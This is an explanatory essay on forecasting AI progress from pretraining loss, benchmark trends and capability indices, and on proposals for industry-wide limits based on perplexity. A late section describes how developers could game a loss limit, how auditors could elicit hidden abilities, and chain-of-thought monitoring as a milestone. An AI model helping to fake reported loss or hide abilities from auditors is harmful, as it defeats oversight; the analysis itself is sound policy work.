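Perplexity scores can improve over time without any progress in training methods. Evaluating a model with a sliding context window, for example, can lower its perplexity by about as much as doubling its training compute. If later papers use such windows more often than earlier ones, Ho's method would count the change as about eight months of algorithmic progress. Test text that leaks into the training data has a similar effect, and Wikipedia articles and copies of them are common in large web collections.

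The benchmark can also hide real progress. A developer who replaces some ordinary prose in the training data with code and mathematics may get a more useful model that predicts WikiText no better. This is a serious problem if most progress comes from changes in training data.

Patel and Han avoided using loss for this reason, and they did find that data mattered most. Their combined gain from data and model recipes amounts to a halving time of 13 months, close to the slow end of Ho's interval. However, they measured it on small models, using test scores instead of perplexity.

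Patel and Han's own results may not carry over to large models. Small models have little capacity, so developers must choose the training text carefully, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that many new model designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, either by preventing instability or by saving memory. Experiments with small models can't detect that benefit, which fits Gundlach's finding that small-scale tests explain only a fraction of the total gain.

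### From a loss of 0.76 to 0.69

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of about 0.76. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects further significant capabilities to appear as models approach a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, which could happen as soon as 2027 if advances in pretraining accelerate.

The middle of that range is 0.07 below GPT-6.2 Astra's loss. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's losses since February 2026, the fall would take a little over five months, until April 2027. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take a little over three years, until early 2030. From the 0.732 that OpenAI's unreleased model had already reached in November 2026, it would take about three months at the fast rate and almost two years at the slow one.

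A forecaster could base an estimate on compute and training methods instead of extending either line. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If compute grows 2.5 times a year and methods improve at Ho's central rate of 2.8 times a year, effective compute grows 7.1 times a year. The table assumes that ten times more effective compute removes 43 percent of the loss above its floor, as in Brandfonbrener's fit for code, and it uses guesses for the floors.

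| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 | Time at 7.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times as much | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 3.6 times as much | 8 months |
| 0.6 | 11 times as much | 14 months |

With the floor fixed at 0.5, the answer is 8 months using Ho's central estimate and ranges only from 6 to 10 months across the confidence interval. In this example, uncertainty about the floor affects the answer more than uncertainty about how fast methods improve.

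These estimates are all well under three years because they assume that a company keeps scaling up. OpenAI's slow progress before 2026 shows how far a single company can fall behind such a trend.

Even if we could accurately predict when a model will reach a loss of 0.69, we would not know from that what the model could do. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's essay connects falling loss with fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open mathematical problems. Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted these matches between loss and ability is strong, because OpenAI made them only after the models existed.

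A few labels added in hindsight don't establish a rule for predicting the next one, and the abilities also depended on post-training. Pachocki's expectation can still be useful as a warning, because each large drop in OpenAI's loss has so far come with important new abilities. OpenAI could make it a testable forecast only by naming, in advance, particular abilities and the losses at which they should appear.

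### Forecasts that skip loss

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores without measuring loss. Each method uses either a model's training compute or its release date. Two of them predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line and then convert that into a score. The general measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

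The team tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next group. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
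| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods both start from the release date. For frontier models, the date reflects both growing compute and improving methods, while compute alone leaves out the improvements in methods. In a separate test on all the models, the date was the worst predictor of scores, and compute was better. Weak models come out every month, so the release date is little guide to how good an average model is. The errors in the table are noisy because few models are on the frontier at any time.

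The compute-based methods also make minor use of loss. To allow for models trained past the compute-optimal point, the team used Hoffmann's formula to calculate the least compute that would have reached the same loss.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the performance of AI agents from release date and Elo because developers of most frontier models no longer publish their training compute. They predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54 percent of SWE-Bench Verified with a simple program around the model and 87 percent with the best available one. The 33-point difference is several times the method's typical error in the backtest. The team warned that the forecasts might be too conservative because they left out gains from letting models reason for longer.

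Trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are simpler still. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. A straight line through the nine record-setting reasoning models up to December 2025 rises by 13 points a year and gives a score of 160.7 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. Extending the older trend from GPT-4 would have given about 146, which is 17 points too low.

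The first forecast was accurate because developers kept training models in much the same way, and the second failed because they introduced a new kind of training, for reasoning. No one could have predicted the size of that change from the scores before September 2024, or from a loss curve, since reasoning training happens after pretraining, which is the stage the curve measures.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, predicted the following months, and repeated this as they added later AI models. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

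On three measures, the best choice was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not settle on a growth rate. Curves that agree over six months can differ enormously over five years, much as loss curves with different floors do.

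The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In that test, models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Pachocki likewise writes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A trend in benchmark scores may therefore overstate progress on work that is hard to grade.

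A trend in scores over time also combines the effects of compute, data, research and post-training, so it can't show what would happen if only one of them changed. A scaling law can at least estimate how much higher the loss would be if a developer had only half the planned compute. Loss curves are most useful to forecasters for conditional questions like this.

### Limits on development based on loss

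Pachocki's proposal to limit AI development relies on loss more heavily than most forecasts do. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Faisal reports that one possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning to check its intentions. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki doesn't specify the level of the first limit or when it would start.

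Loss remains useful for forecasting after models master a benchmark, and developers can measure it before post-training begins. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, as calling perplexity much better than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency account for so much of the current acceleration.

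Kaplan sees three drawbacks to limiting perplexity that a complete system of limits would have to address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026) summarises them: perplexity doesn't correlate well with a model's full range of capabilities, developers can game it, and a limit could push them towards post-training.

Loss correlates poorly with capability, as OpenAI's models illustrate. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable despite its higher loss.

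Gaming matters more for a limit than for a forecast, because a limit gives developers a reason to report a high loss. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training programs and datasets, and train a model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They expect auditors to notice blatant cheating.

Other cases are harder to judge. A developer might start training models to predict several tokens at once, switch to an unusual tokenizer, or add data that makes ordinary text harder to predict. Each change could raise the loss but also have a legitimate purpose.

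Ivanov's estimate for post-training implies that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov adds that half speed is better than no slowdown and might even be the right amount. Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about post-training. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap. They think a lasting slowdown would have to include other limits.

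They also warn about an overhang, meaning progress that researchers make during a pause but don't use. Suppose companies stop at a loss of 0.70 for two years while their training methods keep improving at Ho's central rate. By the end, the companies could train models eight times as efficiently. With a floor of 0.5 and the exponent for code used above, the first model after the pause would have a loss of 0.62 without extra computing power. Much of the delayed progress would arrive at once, and someone could leak or steal the methods before then.

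Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. A temporary pause provides more time, and companies could lift the limit gradually to avoid a sudden jump.

They are also less troubled than Yudkowsky by the lack of a known link between loss and particular abilities, because they think AI development should slow down now, whatever the next threshold is. They would accept stopping at the current loss. Someone who wants to stop only just before a dangerous ability appears needs to know the loss at which it will appear, and nobody has shown that they can predict that.

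Anthropic prefers to compare progress on several measures at once, according to Newsroom America. A capability index, for example, would have caught o3 despite its high loss. Using several measures would also make gaming harder, because a developer would have to distort several of them in the same direction. But each measure needs its own limit, and choosing one for a capability index raises the same difficulty as choosing one for loss. The companies' positions may be similar, since Pachocki's proposal also includes measurements other than perplexity.
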